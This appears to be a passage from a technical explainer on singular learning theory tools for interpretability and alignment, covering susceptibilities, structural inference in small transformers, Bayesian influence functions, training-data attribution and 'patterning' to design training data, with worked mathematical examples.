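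If Vaintrob is right, a trade-off between loss and complexity could still exist, but nobody could calculate the switch point from two fixed LLCs as in the example above. The objection is less of a problem for the experimental work. Vaintrob praises Timaeus's measurements and argues that they rest on general links between statistics and thermodynamics, which don't require the SLT formula to hold.

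### Why simple need not mean misaligned

The formula favours simple solutions, whether or not they are the intended ones. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, ridge regression was simpler than memorising a long list and also worked on new tasks. A developer who wanted a general method would have done better to stop training early.

Another example is grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on unseen data long after it has memorised its training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studied this in small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The memorising and generalising solutions both have almost zero training loss, but the generalising one has a lower LLC. The simpler solution is therefore the one we want, although training reaches it late. Carroll and colleagues note that their version of the trade-off doesn't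 account for transitions like this, in which complexity falls.

None of these experiments compared an aligned solution with a misaligned one, so they don't show which is usually simpler. Intuition is unreliable here, since a rule that is short in English may still have a high LLC in a particular network. Developers who know where a shortcut fails can add training examples where it fails, which widens the loss gap. If they don't know, they would have to change the relative complexity of the solutions instead, which requires measuring how a network's structure responds to its data.

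## How can one measure which data a part of the network responds to?

Susceptibilities measure which data a part of the network responds to. A susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of an observable changes when the data distribution shifts slightly. An observable is any function of the weights, such as the loss on a chosen set of examples. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material's magnetisation responds to a weak external field. Baker and colleagues treat the posterior over the weights as the material and a change in the data as the field.

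### The response as a covariance

Take a network trained on general text, with data distribution q, and let q′ be the distribution of computer code. A mixture in which code has a share h is

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

Because the loss is an average over examples, the loss on the mixture is the same mixture of the two losses:

L_h(w) = (1 − h)·L(w) + h·L′(w) = L(w) + h·ΔL(w)

Here L is the loss on text, L′ is the loss on code, and ΔL = L′ − L is the difference between them for a given setting of the weights. These losses are averages over the whole distribution rather than over n sampled examples, so L_h changes smoothly with h. If ⟨f⟩_h is the average of an observable f over the posterior for the mixture, the susceptibility of f is

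χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨f⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

The inverse temperature, β, multiplies the loss in the posterior's exponent and so controls how tightly the posterior concentrates on low-loss weights.

Estimating this derivative directly would mean sampling from a new posterior for every q′ of interest, but a short calculation makes that unnecessary. Adding h·ΔL to the loss multiplies the posterior probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−nβh·ΔL), apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new average is therefore a ratio of two averages over the original posterior:

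⟨f⟩_h = ⟨f·exp(−nβh·ΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβh·ΔL)⟩

When h is small, exp(−nβh·ΔL) is close to 1 − nβh·ΔL. The numerator becomes ⟨f⟩ − nβh⟨f·ΔL⟩, and the denominator becomes 1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing one by the other and dropping terms in h² and higher gives

⟨f⟩_h ≈ ⟨f⟩ − nβh·(⟨f·ΔL⟩ − ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of f and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Taking the derivative and dividing by nβ leaves

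χ = −Cov(f, ΔL)

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains the result by picturing the posterior as a cloud of sampled weights. Shifting the data towards code moves probability from samples that do unusually badly on code compared with text to samples that do unusually well. The average of f therefore rises if f tends to be higher in the second group, and stays the same to first order if f has no covariance with ΔL. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) notes that physicists know this kind of identity as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which connects how a system responds to a small push with how it fluctuates without one.

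A model with a single weight makes it possible to check the formula by hand. Let the loss be w²/2 on the first distribution and (w − 1)²/2 on the second, so that the best weight is 0 for one and 1 for the other, and let the observable be w itself. The loss on the mixture is

(1 − h)·w²/2 + h·(w − 1)²/2 = (w − h)²/2 + a term that doesn't depend on w

With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on h with variance 1/(nβ). Its mean is h, which changes at a rate of 1 as h increases, and dividing by nβ gives χ = 1/(nβ). The covariance formula gives the same result using only the posterior at h = 0. Since ΔL = 1/2 − w, Cov(w, ΔL) = −Var(w) = −1/(nβ), so χ is again 1/(nβ). If nβ is 100, the samples have a variance of 0.01. Mixing in 10% of the second distribution should then move the mean by 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1, which matches the exact mean, h = 0.1.

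The prediction is exact here because the mean moves in proportion to h. If the observable were w², its average would rise by h², but its susceptibility would be zero because the derivative measures only changes proportional to h.

A shift towards code is a shift towards many individual examples at once. For a single example z with loss ℓ_z, the difference ΔL is ℓ_z − L, so the response is

χ_z = −Cov(f, ℓ_z − L)

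For any other q′, L′ is the average of ℓ_z over examples drawn from q′. The covariance of f with an average is the average of the covariances, so

χ = Σ q′(z)·χ_z

The responses to single examples therefore determine the response to any shift. If 70% of the examples in q′ have a response of 2 and the rest have a response of −1, the response to q′ is 1.1. If q′ is the same as q, the responses average to zero, as they should when the data don't change.

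Baker and colleagues tested this relation on a language model. They estimated the response to whole datasets by mixing in 10% of each, and compared the results with averages of the responses to single tokens (words or word fragments). Because of the 10% mixture, the averages should have been ten times as large. The fitted slope was 9.79, and the correlation was 0.958. The two estimates therefore agree, although both depend on the same sampling method.

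### Isolating one attention head

The choice of observable determines what a susceptibility describes. If f is the loss on a test question, χ_z estimates how much a training example affects the answer, which is a form of influence function. To study one part of a network, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues instead freeze every weight outside the head at its trained value and let only the head's own weights vary. Their observable is the resulting rise in the overall loss:

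f_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*), with all weights outside head C fixed

Wang and Murfet describe the average of this observable as a measure of the head's slack, or how far its weights can vary without raising the loss much. The average multiplied by nβ is the usual estimate of the head's LLC, so the head's susceptibility is a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

To estimate the susceptibility, Baker and colleagues sampled weights with SGLD and added a pull towards the trained weights to keep the samples nearby. The pull also affects the size of the response. With their settings (nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 300), the response in the one-weight example would fall from 1/30 to 1/330. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that estimators of this kind converge on the true values as the number of examples grows, but it doesn't establish how accurate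 they are in practice. Response sizes are also hard to compare between datasets, because a dataset very unlike the training data is a larger shift.

The sign is easier to interpret. Once each head's average response is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, and Baker and colleagues say the head "expresses" the token. A positive value means the same changes tend to make the token more probable, and they say the head "suppresses" it. Some heads had positive values on repeated phrases such as "Prior Art". Such a head might be predicting a different continuation or just lowering the probability of this one.

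The next step is to arrange the responses in a table with one row for each token in its context and one column for each head. This is the response matrix, X. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, writes it as a sum of simple parts:

X = σ₁·a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂·a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each a is a list of scores for the tokens, each b is a list of scores for the heads, and σ is the strength of the link between them. Suppose two heads respond negatively to every repeated phrase and all the others respond positively. One term of the sum would then have an a with high scores for repeated phrases and a b with opposite signs for the two groups of heads. Wang and Murfet call the a lists principal data patterns and the b lists principal structures. Shifting the data along a pattern changes the observables along the paired structure, which makes it possible to work backwards from a desired structure to the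 data.

Baker and colleagues call this approach structural inference. It resembles a method in genetics in which biologists expose cells to different conditions and group the genes whose activity rises and falls together. The groups suggest which genes work together, even if nobody yet knows what each gene does.

### The induction circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the language model that researchers had studied in 2024. The model has about three million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, and it was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, including code, patents, emails and legal opinions. They standardised each column of the response matrix and decomposed the two layers separately into principal components, the first of which explains the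 most variation.

| Component | Variance explained, first layer | Variance explained, second layer | Main data pattern | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets, as opposed to word starts and spaces | All heads, in the same direction |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated phrases, as opposed to word endings | The induction circuit, as opposed to the other heads |
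| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, among others | Five heads, three of them known to match brackets |

Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation, or finding where words begin and end. The way they estimate susceptibilities may also contribute to its dominance. One term in their formula multiplies each head's average rise in loss by how a token's loss changes when all the network's weights vary. The second factor is the same for every head, so the term adds a common pattern to every column, scaled by that head's average rise in loss.

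The second component separates the induction circuit from the rest of the network. Five heads had positive scores: two that continue repeated phrases, two that attend to the previous token, and one that attends to the current token. All the other heads had negative scores. The decomposition used no information about what each head does, and Baker and colleagues found the same division in four networks trained from different random starting weights. Different heads did these jobs in different networks, so the result can't depend on a head's position. However, the idealised description of an induction circuit doesn't include the current-token head, so the match depends partly on counting that head as a member.

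The component also accounts for less than 2% of the variance in either layer. Researchers recognised it as important because they already knew about the circuit. In a network with unknown circuits, it would be harder to tell which small components mattered. The third component, for example, includes three heads known to match brackets but also responds to other patterns, and Baker and colleagues are less sure what it represents.

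Responses to single tokens can explain why a head reacts strongly to a dataset. One head in the first layer had an unusually negative response to computer code. Baker and colleagues compared it with another head in the same layer on about 163,000 tokens of code, of which about 43,000 were spaces. The first head's average response to a space was −1.89, and the second's was −1.49. The gap on spaces accounted for more than a quarter of the difference between the two heads' total negative responses.

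A head's response to the same token can also depend on context. One head's response to "to" was positive in ordinary English sentences and negative in mathematical typesetting commands. Another head's response to a slash was positive in web addresses and negative between alternatives, as in "either/or".

These responses differ from the results of ablation, the common technique of disabling a head and seeing which predictions get worse. For the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, the correlation between the two was close to zero. In one legal text, the repeated phrases stood out in a head's responses but not in its ablation results. Noise in the susceptibilities is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because they recovered the induction circuit in all four networks.

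### Following the structure through training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed the responses of the same network through training. It described each token by 16 numbers, one for its response in each of the 16 heads, and plotted the tokens on a map using a program called UMAP, which is designed to place tokens with similar numbers close together.

The result was a long, thin shape they called the "rainbow serpent", after the colours they gave to different kinds of token. Its length corresponds to the first principal component, which explained 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. As the network learned, the kinds of token separated into stripes along the body.

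The induction circuit made the serpent thicker. At step 9,000 the repeated phrases were still mixed in with other tokens, and by step 17,500 they had moved to one side. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among repeated phrases rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The timing matches earlier measurements of when the circuit formed, which used the LLC and tests designed for the circuit.

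Wang and colleagues also found a structure on the map that nobody had been looking for. Many of the spaces that follow other spaces separated from the body and later rejoined it as a "spacing fin". Tokens further out along the fin generally had more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues infer that the network had learned to distinguish spaces by counting them, probably using many heads together, but they can't yet explain how. The fin may be prominent partly because the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, often treats a space as a separate token.

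The maps of all four networks had a similar overall shape and developed in similar ways, even though the networks used different heads for the same jobs. This suggests that the data and architecture determine the broad organisation, and that random starting weights influence which heads do which jobs. If so, choosing the data might control the organisation without controlling the role of each head. But UMAP can distort distances, so the maps are better evidence of which tokens are close together than of the serpent's exact shape.

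### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Principal components may be too simple for networks that have learned hundreds of patterns. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for clusters of tokens that produce similar responses in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. The title refers to how chemists infer a material's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs.

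They offer a mathematical reason to expect clusters. In their analysis, text contains many patterns that help explain why one token follows another. Apart from a constant, the response to a token is a sum over these patterns. Each term is how strongly the pattern applies to the token, multiplied by how strongly the network responds to the pattern. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar responses. Two tokens can also have similar responses because the network hasn't learned the pattern that distinguishes them. Nobody can calculate the full set of patterns in real text, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular pattern remains a hypothesis.

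Gordon and colleagues measured responses for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. They connected each token to the tokens with the most similar responses, then searched for clusters of tokens with many connections to each other and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters. A language model wrote a label for each one, which the researchers checked. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

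Many clusters reflect what a token does rather than which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication belongs to different clusters from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket in a mathematical function is separate from one that introduces a multiple-choice answer. Conversely, the letters h, u, y, o and w belong to one cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters follow the parts of a web page's code in order, from the opening of a tag to its name, attributes and closing.

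Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a recognisable topic or grammatical role. Gordon and colleagues counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from other clusters. By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature.

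This is useful evidence because the two methods start from different measurements. It would be stronger if the features had come from the same model. They came from Pythia-70M, which is five times as large, because suitable features weren't available for the smaller model. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate. Their method puts each token in at most one cluster, but several features can be active on the same token, so a real pattern could fail to match. Some clusters also contain only one kind of token, such as the word "will", and a feature for that word could match the cluster even if the two methods had detected different computations.

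When Gordon and colleagues measured responses in larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, the tokens in each cluster were still better connected to each other than random groups of tokens were. But when they searched these models for new clusters, they found only 241 to 358, fewer than in the smallest model. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the decline suggests that the method misses some. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling may be harder with more weights, distances may be noisier with more heads, or responses to many patterns may blur together.

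Cost is another constraint, because each head requires its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues measured all 384 heads in each of two larger Pythia models at a single point in training. This cost about $2,000 for the model with 410 million weights and about $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion.

### What responses add to activations

Activations show what a network computes for a given input. A language model's activations for a context are the same whichever token comes next, because that token isn't part of the input. A susceptibility also depends on the next token and on how the loss changes as the weights vary, so it can show that a head is involved in making one continuation more probable and another less probable. It also connects the head to the training data, which activations alone don't do. Under the assumptions of SLT, a head's response to an example approximates how the head's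 contribution to the error on new data would change if that example became more common.

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the method to an agent that learned to act in a simple grid world. They argue that susceptibilities revealed changes inside the agent that they could not have detected from its learned behaviour alone.

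However, measuring a response doesn't explain the algorithm that produces it. The spacing fin shows that the network treats spaces differently depending on how many came before, but finding out how it counts them would require tracing the computation through the heads. Wang and colleagues therefore expect structural inference to complement the study of circuits by finding structures that other researchers can then analyze.

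A susceptibility also does not directly measure what happens when training continues. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that a susceptibility is an average over weights near the trained ones, whereas further training follows a particular path. Truong measured such paths in small networks that had learned addition modulo 97. After Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, each network's later test loss changed by a highly reproducible amount.

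Truong then tried to predict these changes from 15 measurements of the weights, activations and optimiser. The measurements helped to predict differences between points in the same training run, but did not reliably identify points in separate runs that would respond alike. Susceptibilities were not among the 15, so this isn't direct evidence against them, but it shows that a measurement can contain information about future training without reliably predicting which networks will respond alike.

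The most direct check is to change the data and train again. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, did this with a 15-million-weight transformer that learned to generate grids of filled and empty squares. Every training grid had a connected path of filled squares from bottom to top, and the grids varied in density. Susceptibilities for the squares that had to be filled for a path to exist suggested that the network would learn about paths more easily from sparser grids. On retraining, networks that saw more of the sparse grids did learn to produce connected paths faster, and networks that saw more of the dense grids learned more slowly.

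Hitchcock and colleagues also trained a network to simulate colliding particles, and found that a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions. In both experiments the observable was a loss on some set of data rather than the slack of an attention head. The retraining result therefore supports using susceptibilities to choose data, but it doesn't show whether a chosen shift would change a particular head as predicted.

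## How does this differ from tracing an output to its training examples?

Data attribution starts from something a model did, such as giving a wrong answer, and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. The direct test for one example is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs, so researchers estimate the outcome instead. The susceptibility of an attention head starts from a part of the network rather than from an answer, but the mathematics is nearly the same.

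### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. Suppose training has reached w*, a minimum of the total loss. Giving example z an extra weight ε adds ε·ℓ_z to the loss, so the ground at w* now has a slope of ε∇ℓ_z and the minimum moves. How far it moves depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss:

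w_new ≈ w* − ε·H⁻¹∇ℓ_z(w*)

Steep curvature means a small move, and shallow curvature a large one. Multiplying by the slope of the observable φ gives the influence of z on φ:

IF(z, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(w*)

If φ is the loss on a test question, a negative influence means that more weight on z would improve the answer.

For example, suppose one weight w is fitted to 100 numbers, with a loss of (w − x)²/2 for each number x. The best weight is the average. If 99 of the numbers are 0 and the last is 100, then w* = 1, H = 100, and the slope of the last number's loss is 1 − 100 = −99. Removing that number means setting ε to −1, so the formula predicts that the weight shifts by −0.99, to 0.01, while the true new average is 0.

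Statisticians developed this method in the 1970s. Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues applied it to large language models in 2023. The full Hessian of a large network is far too big to invert, so Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian using smaller matrices.

In a singular model, the Hessian may have no inverse. Take the loss a²b² from the two-weight network, at the point a = 0, b = 1. The curvature is 2 in the direction of a and 0 in the direction of b, so inverting the Hessian means dividing by zero. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant γ to every curvature, which turns 1/0 into 1/γ. The result depends on γ. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence in *Under the Influence* that such remedies move the estimate away from the effect of removing an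 example. They also note that developers rarely train networks all the way to a minimum, although the formula assumes they do.

### Replacing the Hessian with samples

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by asking how the posterior average of φ changes, instead of its value at a single minimum. By the covariance identity behind susceptibilities, the Bayesian influence function (BIF) is

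BIF(z, φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z)

This covariance is well defined even where the Hessian can't be inverted. For example, a loss of w⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, but the posterior around that minimum still has a finite spread.

The BIF is a susceptibility whose observable is the loss on one example. Apart from a scale factor, the susceptibility to example z was −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L), which equals the BIF plus Cov(φ, L). The extra term arises because increasing the weight of one example reduces the weight of the others. It is the same for every z, so both measures rank the training examples identically. If φ is the loss on a second example, the covariance is symmetric, so the two examples influence each other equally.

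For a regular model with plenty of data, the BIF reduces to the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues also show that when they add the pull that keeps samples near the trained weights, the BIF equals, to a first approximation, the damped influence function, with the strength of the pull as the damping constant. Sampling therefore still requires choosing γ, but it accounts for the shape of the loss beyond its curvature, and it works for any architecture and at any point in training.

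Kreer and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the CIFAR-10 images and measured how well each attribution method had predicted the losses on 10,000 test images. The BIF matched EK-FAC within the margin of error on larger datasets and did slightly better on smaller ones. Both outperformed TRAK, which works with compressed gradients, and gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF. However, the scores of all the methods rose and fell together across five repeats with different random seeds. Kreer and colleagues concluded that either the test is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

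The BIF did worse on language. For Pythia-14M fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the BIF's predictions had an average correlation of 0.110 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior and expect better samplers to close the gap.

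The BIF's advantage in large models is speed. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion weights, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 test questions. Most of EK-FAC's running time goes to preparation that it can reuse, so it becomes the faster method when there are many questions. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much computation, so the comparison didn't measure accuracy. When Kreer and colleagues tested which sequences had most influenced a statement by Pythia-2.8B about its objectives, neither method gave results that a person could easily interpret. The BIF's highest scores mostly reflected shared words, a pattern that Grosse and colleagues had found in small models. Its scores for pairs of single tokens made more sense, linking "She" with "elle" and "3" with "three".

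*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same covariance to map which inputs a network treats alike. The loss kernel is a table of covariances between the losses on each pair of inputs, whether or not the network trained on them. In a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97, the inputs separated by operation, with covariances close to zero between addition inputs and division inputs. For an image classifier, the map roughly followed the categories of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, with animals on one side and objects on the other. Adam and colleagues stress that the kernel shows correlation rather than causation, and suggest using it to find inputs worth studying further.

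### Following the whole training run

The most accurate predictions now come from methods that differentiate through training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on the weight given to each example. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's weight would alter one of the model's predictions. When random 1% subsets were removed from a ResNet-9's training data, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

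These figures are not directly comparable with those for the BIF, since Ilyas and Engstrom hold the randomness of training fixed. Their question is arguably more useful to a developer who wants to explain one particular model. But each prediction requires its own pass back through the training run, which takes about as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by combining many predictions in each pass and estimating the individual results. The BIF can work from a single saved copy of the network, so it is practical where nobody can repeat the original run.

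### Influence that changes during training

An example that helps a network at one stage of training can hold it back at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive this from the SLT account of phase transitions. Suppose the posterior is divided between an old solution u and a new solution v, with shares π_u and π_v. The covariance between the losses on two examples, i and j, is then the average covariance within each solution plus

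π_u·π_v·(μ_i,u − μ_i,v)·(μ_j,u − μ_j,v)

where μ_i,u is the average loss on example i under solution u, and so on. If v lowers the loss by 2 on one example and by 1 on the other, this term is 0.5 when the posterior is evenly split and about 0.02 when one solution has 99% of it. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign, since two examples may have opposite covariances under the two solutions.

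Lee and colleagues first checked this on a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow during the first stage, but made the sparrow harder to learn once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. In another test, they removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data. This did the most harm to learning about the cat when they removed the dog at around pass 3,000, and helped that learning the most at around pass 6,000.

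Very early in Pythia-14M's training, opening brackets helped the network learn about closing brackets and vice versa, but soon each hindered learning about the other. The influence of repeated phrases on each other grew from about step 128, peaked at around step 30,000 and then declined, roughly in line with earlier measurements of the induction circuit.

The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from an experiment on a language model with three million weights. Lee and colleagues made the loss on repeated phrases count four times as much during a single window of 500 training steps, and varied when the window began.

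| Start of the window | Effect on the induction circuit |
|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | Formed late or failed to become stable |
| Step 2,000 | Learning much as usual |
| Steps 4,000 and 5,000 | Formed sooner |

In a network trained without the extra weight, the BIF between repeated phrases fell slowly until about step 2,000, then quickly. The rapid fall coincided with the period in which extra weight helped. All the runs used the same initial parameters and data order, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how much that effect varies between networks.

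An attribution score calculated only at the end of training can miss an example that mattered early on, or give its early influence the wrong sign. Adding up the example's influence over the whole run doesn't fully solve this, because help at one stage can cancel harm at another. The total may correctly indicate what would happen without the example, but it doesn't show when to include the example or which structure it helped to build. To learn that, developers need to save copies of the network throughout training.

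### What attribution can support in alignment

The most obvious use of attribution in alignment is to find what causes an unwanted behaviour so that developers can change the data. Researchers have traced a side effect to short-refusal pairs in an alignment dataset. But a high influence score is weaker evidence of a cause than it may seem.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential training examples contain what the model needed to learn. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then trained one GPT-2-style model on all the data and another without the sentences containing that pattern or fact, to check that the model had learned it from those sentences. On average, the examples that three attribution methods ranked highest were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The BIF was not one of the three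 methods.

Part of the problem may be the choice of observable. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) found that using the loss on a test example tends to pick out training data about general concepts in the question. An observable based on the specific trait of interest picked out the relevant data more directly.

Attribution also becomes harder when many examples carry the same pattern. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive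 names in the facts. Yu and colleagues found that the attribution methods were averaging a few informative tokens with many irrelevant ones. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share they found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Repetition causes a second difficulty, which better scoring doesn't solve. Suppose any one of 50 documents is enough to teach a model a harmful habit. Removing one changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero. Adding up the 50 influences predicts that removing all 50 documents would have almost no effect, when in fact the habit would disappear. Tests that remove random subsets rarely reveal this error, because a random 1% of the data will almost never include all 50 documents. Susceptibilities to single examples are also additive, so they have the same weakness.

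Attribution is therefore better at identifying training examples that might have caused a behaviour than at establishing which ones did. Developers can group similar examples, remove or rewrite the whole group, and retrain to see whether the behaviour changes. This check matters because influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes. Comparing several attribution methods also helps. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

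Tracing also requires developers to know which output to explain. In the bracket networks, both rules give the right answer on every training string, so there is no mistake to trace until someone tries a string such as "))((". An attention head's susceptibility can show that two kinds of data affect the head differently before anyone has seen the model fail, because its observable describes the head rather than a particular output. Someone still has to work out whether the difference matters.

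## Can the measurement be inverted to choose training data?

A susceptibility predicts how a network will respond to a small change in its data. In patterning, a developer instead starts with the desired response and calculates which change in the data should produce it. Wang and Murfet call patterning the dual of interpretability because both use the same equation but solve it for different unknowns. The name refers to pattern formation in embryos and to lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon chips. Wang and colleagues explain in *Patterning in Practice* that in both cases, controlled signals from outside imprint a structure on something that is still developing.

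| | Reading a trained network | Designing its data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A trained network and its data | A desired change in the network |
| Result | How each part of the network responds to each kind of data | A change in the data that should produce the desired change |
| What it needs from the other | A test of whether the measured responses are right | The measured responses, and an idea of which structures matter |

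Developers need a measurement that picks out a structure, such as an induction circuit, before they can choose training data to strengthen it. But the measurement can mislead if nobody tests it. Li and colleagues found attention heads that tracked the nesting of brackets, and used them to predict which networks would follow the nesting rule. When they disabled the heads, they found that some had been working against the rule. A structure that predicts a behaviour therefore doesn't have to cause it. Retraining on altered data is a more direct test of cause. Truong also points out that a susceptibility comes with no separate training run to show whether the response is reproducible, and retraining helps fill that gap.

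### Solving for the data

Let μ be the list of posterior averages of the observables, and dμ a small change in them. Let dh be the list of changes in the amounts of different kinds of data. If the changes are small enough for their effects to add up, then, apart from the constant nβ,

dμ = χ dh

Here χ is the response matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so that each row belongs to an observable and each column to a kind of data. There are usually far more kinds of data than observables, because every token in its context can count as a separate kind. Many different changes in the data would then produce the same dμ. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, χ†, picks the smallest of them, measured by the sum of squares:

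dh = χ† dμ

Wang and Murfet call this the fundamental equation of patterning.

For example, suppose a developer can vary the amounts of code, patents and emails, and tracks two observables. The first has responses (2, −1, −1) to the three kinds of text, and the second has responses (0, 1, −1). Each observable's responses add up to zero because increasing all three kinds equally doesn't change the mixture. The developer wants to raise both observables by 1, so the target is (1, 1).

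The two rows are at right angles (2×0 − 1×1 + 1×1 = 0), which means that the developer can deal with them separately. Dividing each row by its squared length, 6 for the first and 2 for the second, and adding the results gives

(1/6)·(2, −1, −1) + (1/2)·(0, 1, −1) = (1/3, 1/3, −2/3)

The solution is to add equal amounts of code and patents and remove twice as much email. The first observable then changes by 2/3 − 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and the second by 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.

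If code, patents and emails each make up a third of the data, the full change is impossible because it would remove emails equal to two-thirds of the total. The equation also holds only for small changes. Reaching a tenth of the target takes a tenth of the change, which would make the mixture about 36.7% code, 36.7% patents and 26.7% emails.

Inverting the matrix can give a different answer from adding the data with the strongest response. Suppose the second observable had responses (2, 0, −2), and the developer wanted to raise it by 1 without changing the first. Adding code would raise both observables equally. The solution is (0, 1/2, −1/2), which keeps the amount of code the same and replaces some emails with patents. In real text, each pattern is spread across many examples that also contain other patterns, so deleting examples of an unwanted pattern can disturb the others.

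The singular value decomposition of χ, which links each data pattern a to a structure b with strength σ, shows how much the data must change to reach a given target. The pseudo-inverse reverses each link and divides by its strength:

χ† = (1/σ₁)·a₁b₁ᵀ + (1/σ₂)·a₂b₂ᵀ + …

A structure that responds a tenth as strongly needs ten times as large a change in the data for the same effect. If the second row in the example were (0, 0.1, −0.1), reaching even a tenth of the original target would require increasing patents from 33% of the data to 82% and cutting emails to −18%, which is impossible.

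Dividing by a small σ also magnifies errors. If researchers measured that row as (0, 0.05, −0.05), they would calculate twice the change needed. According to Wang and colleagues, Elliott and Murfet warn that a good estimate of χ doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its pseudo-inverse. Ridge regularisation addresses this by replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + κ), where κ is a small positive constant. This prevents the weakest links from dominating the answer, but the result doesn't quite reach the target.

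Some targets can't be reached, no matter how much the data mixture changes. Suppose a third observable's response is always the sum of the first two observables' responses, so that its row is (2, 0, −2). Then no mixture of code, patents and emails can raise the first two by 1 and leave the third unchanged. For that target, (1, 1, 0), the pseudo-inverse finds the data change that produces the closest achievable response, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). For the target (1, 1, −1), which is at right angles to every response the data can produce, the pseudo-inverse leaves the data unchanged. To reach either target, a developer would need other kinds of data or a different kind of intervention.

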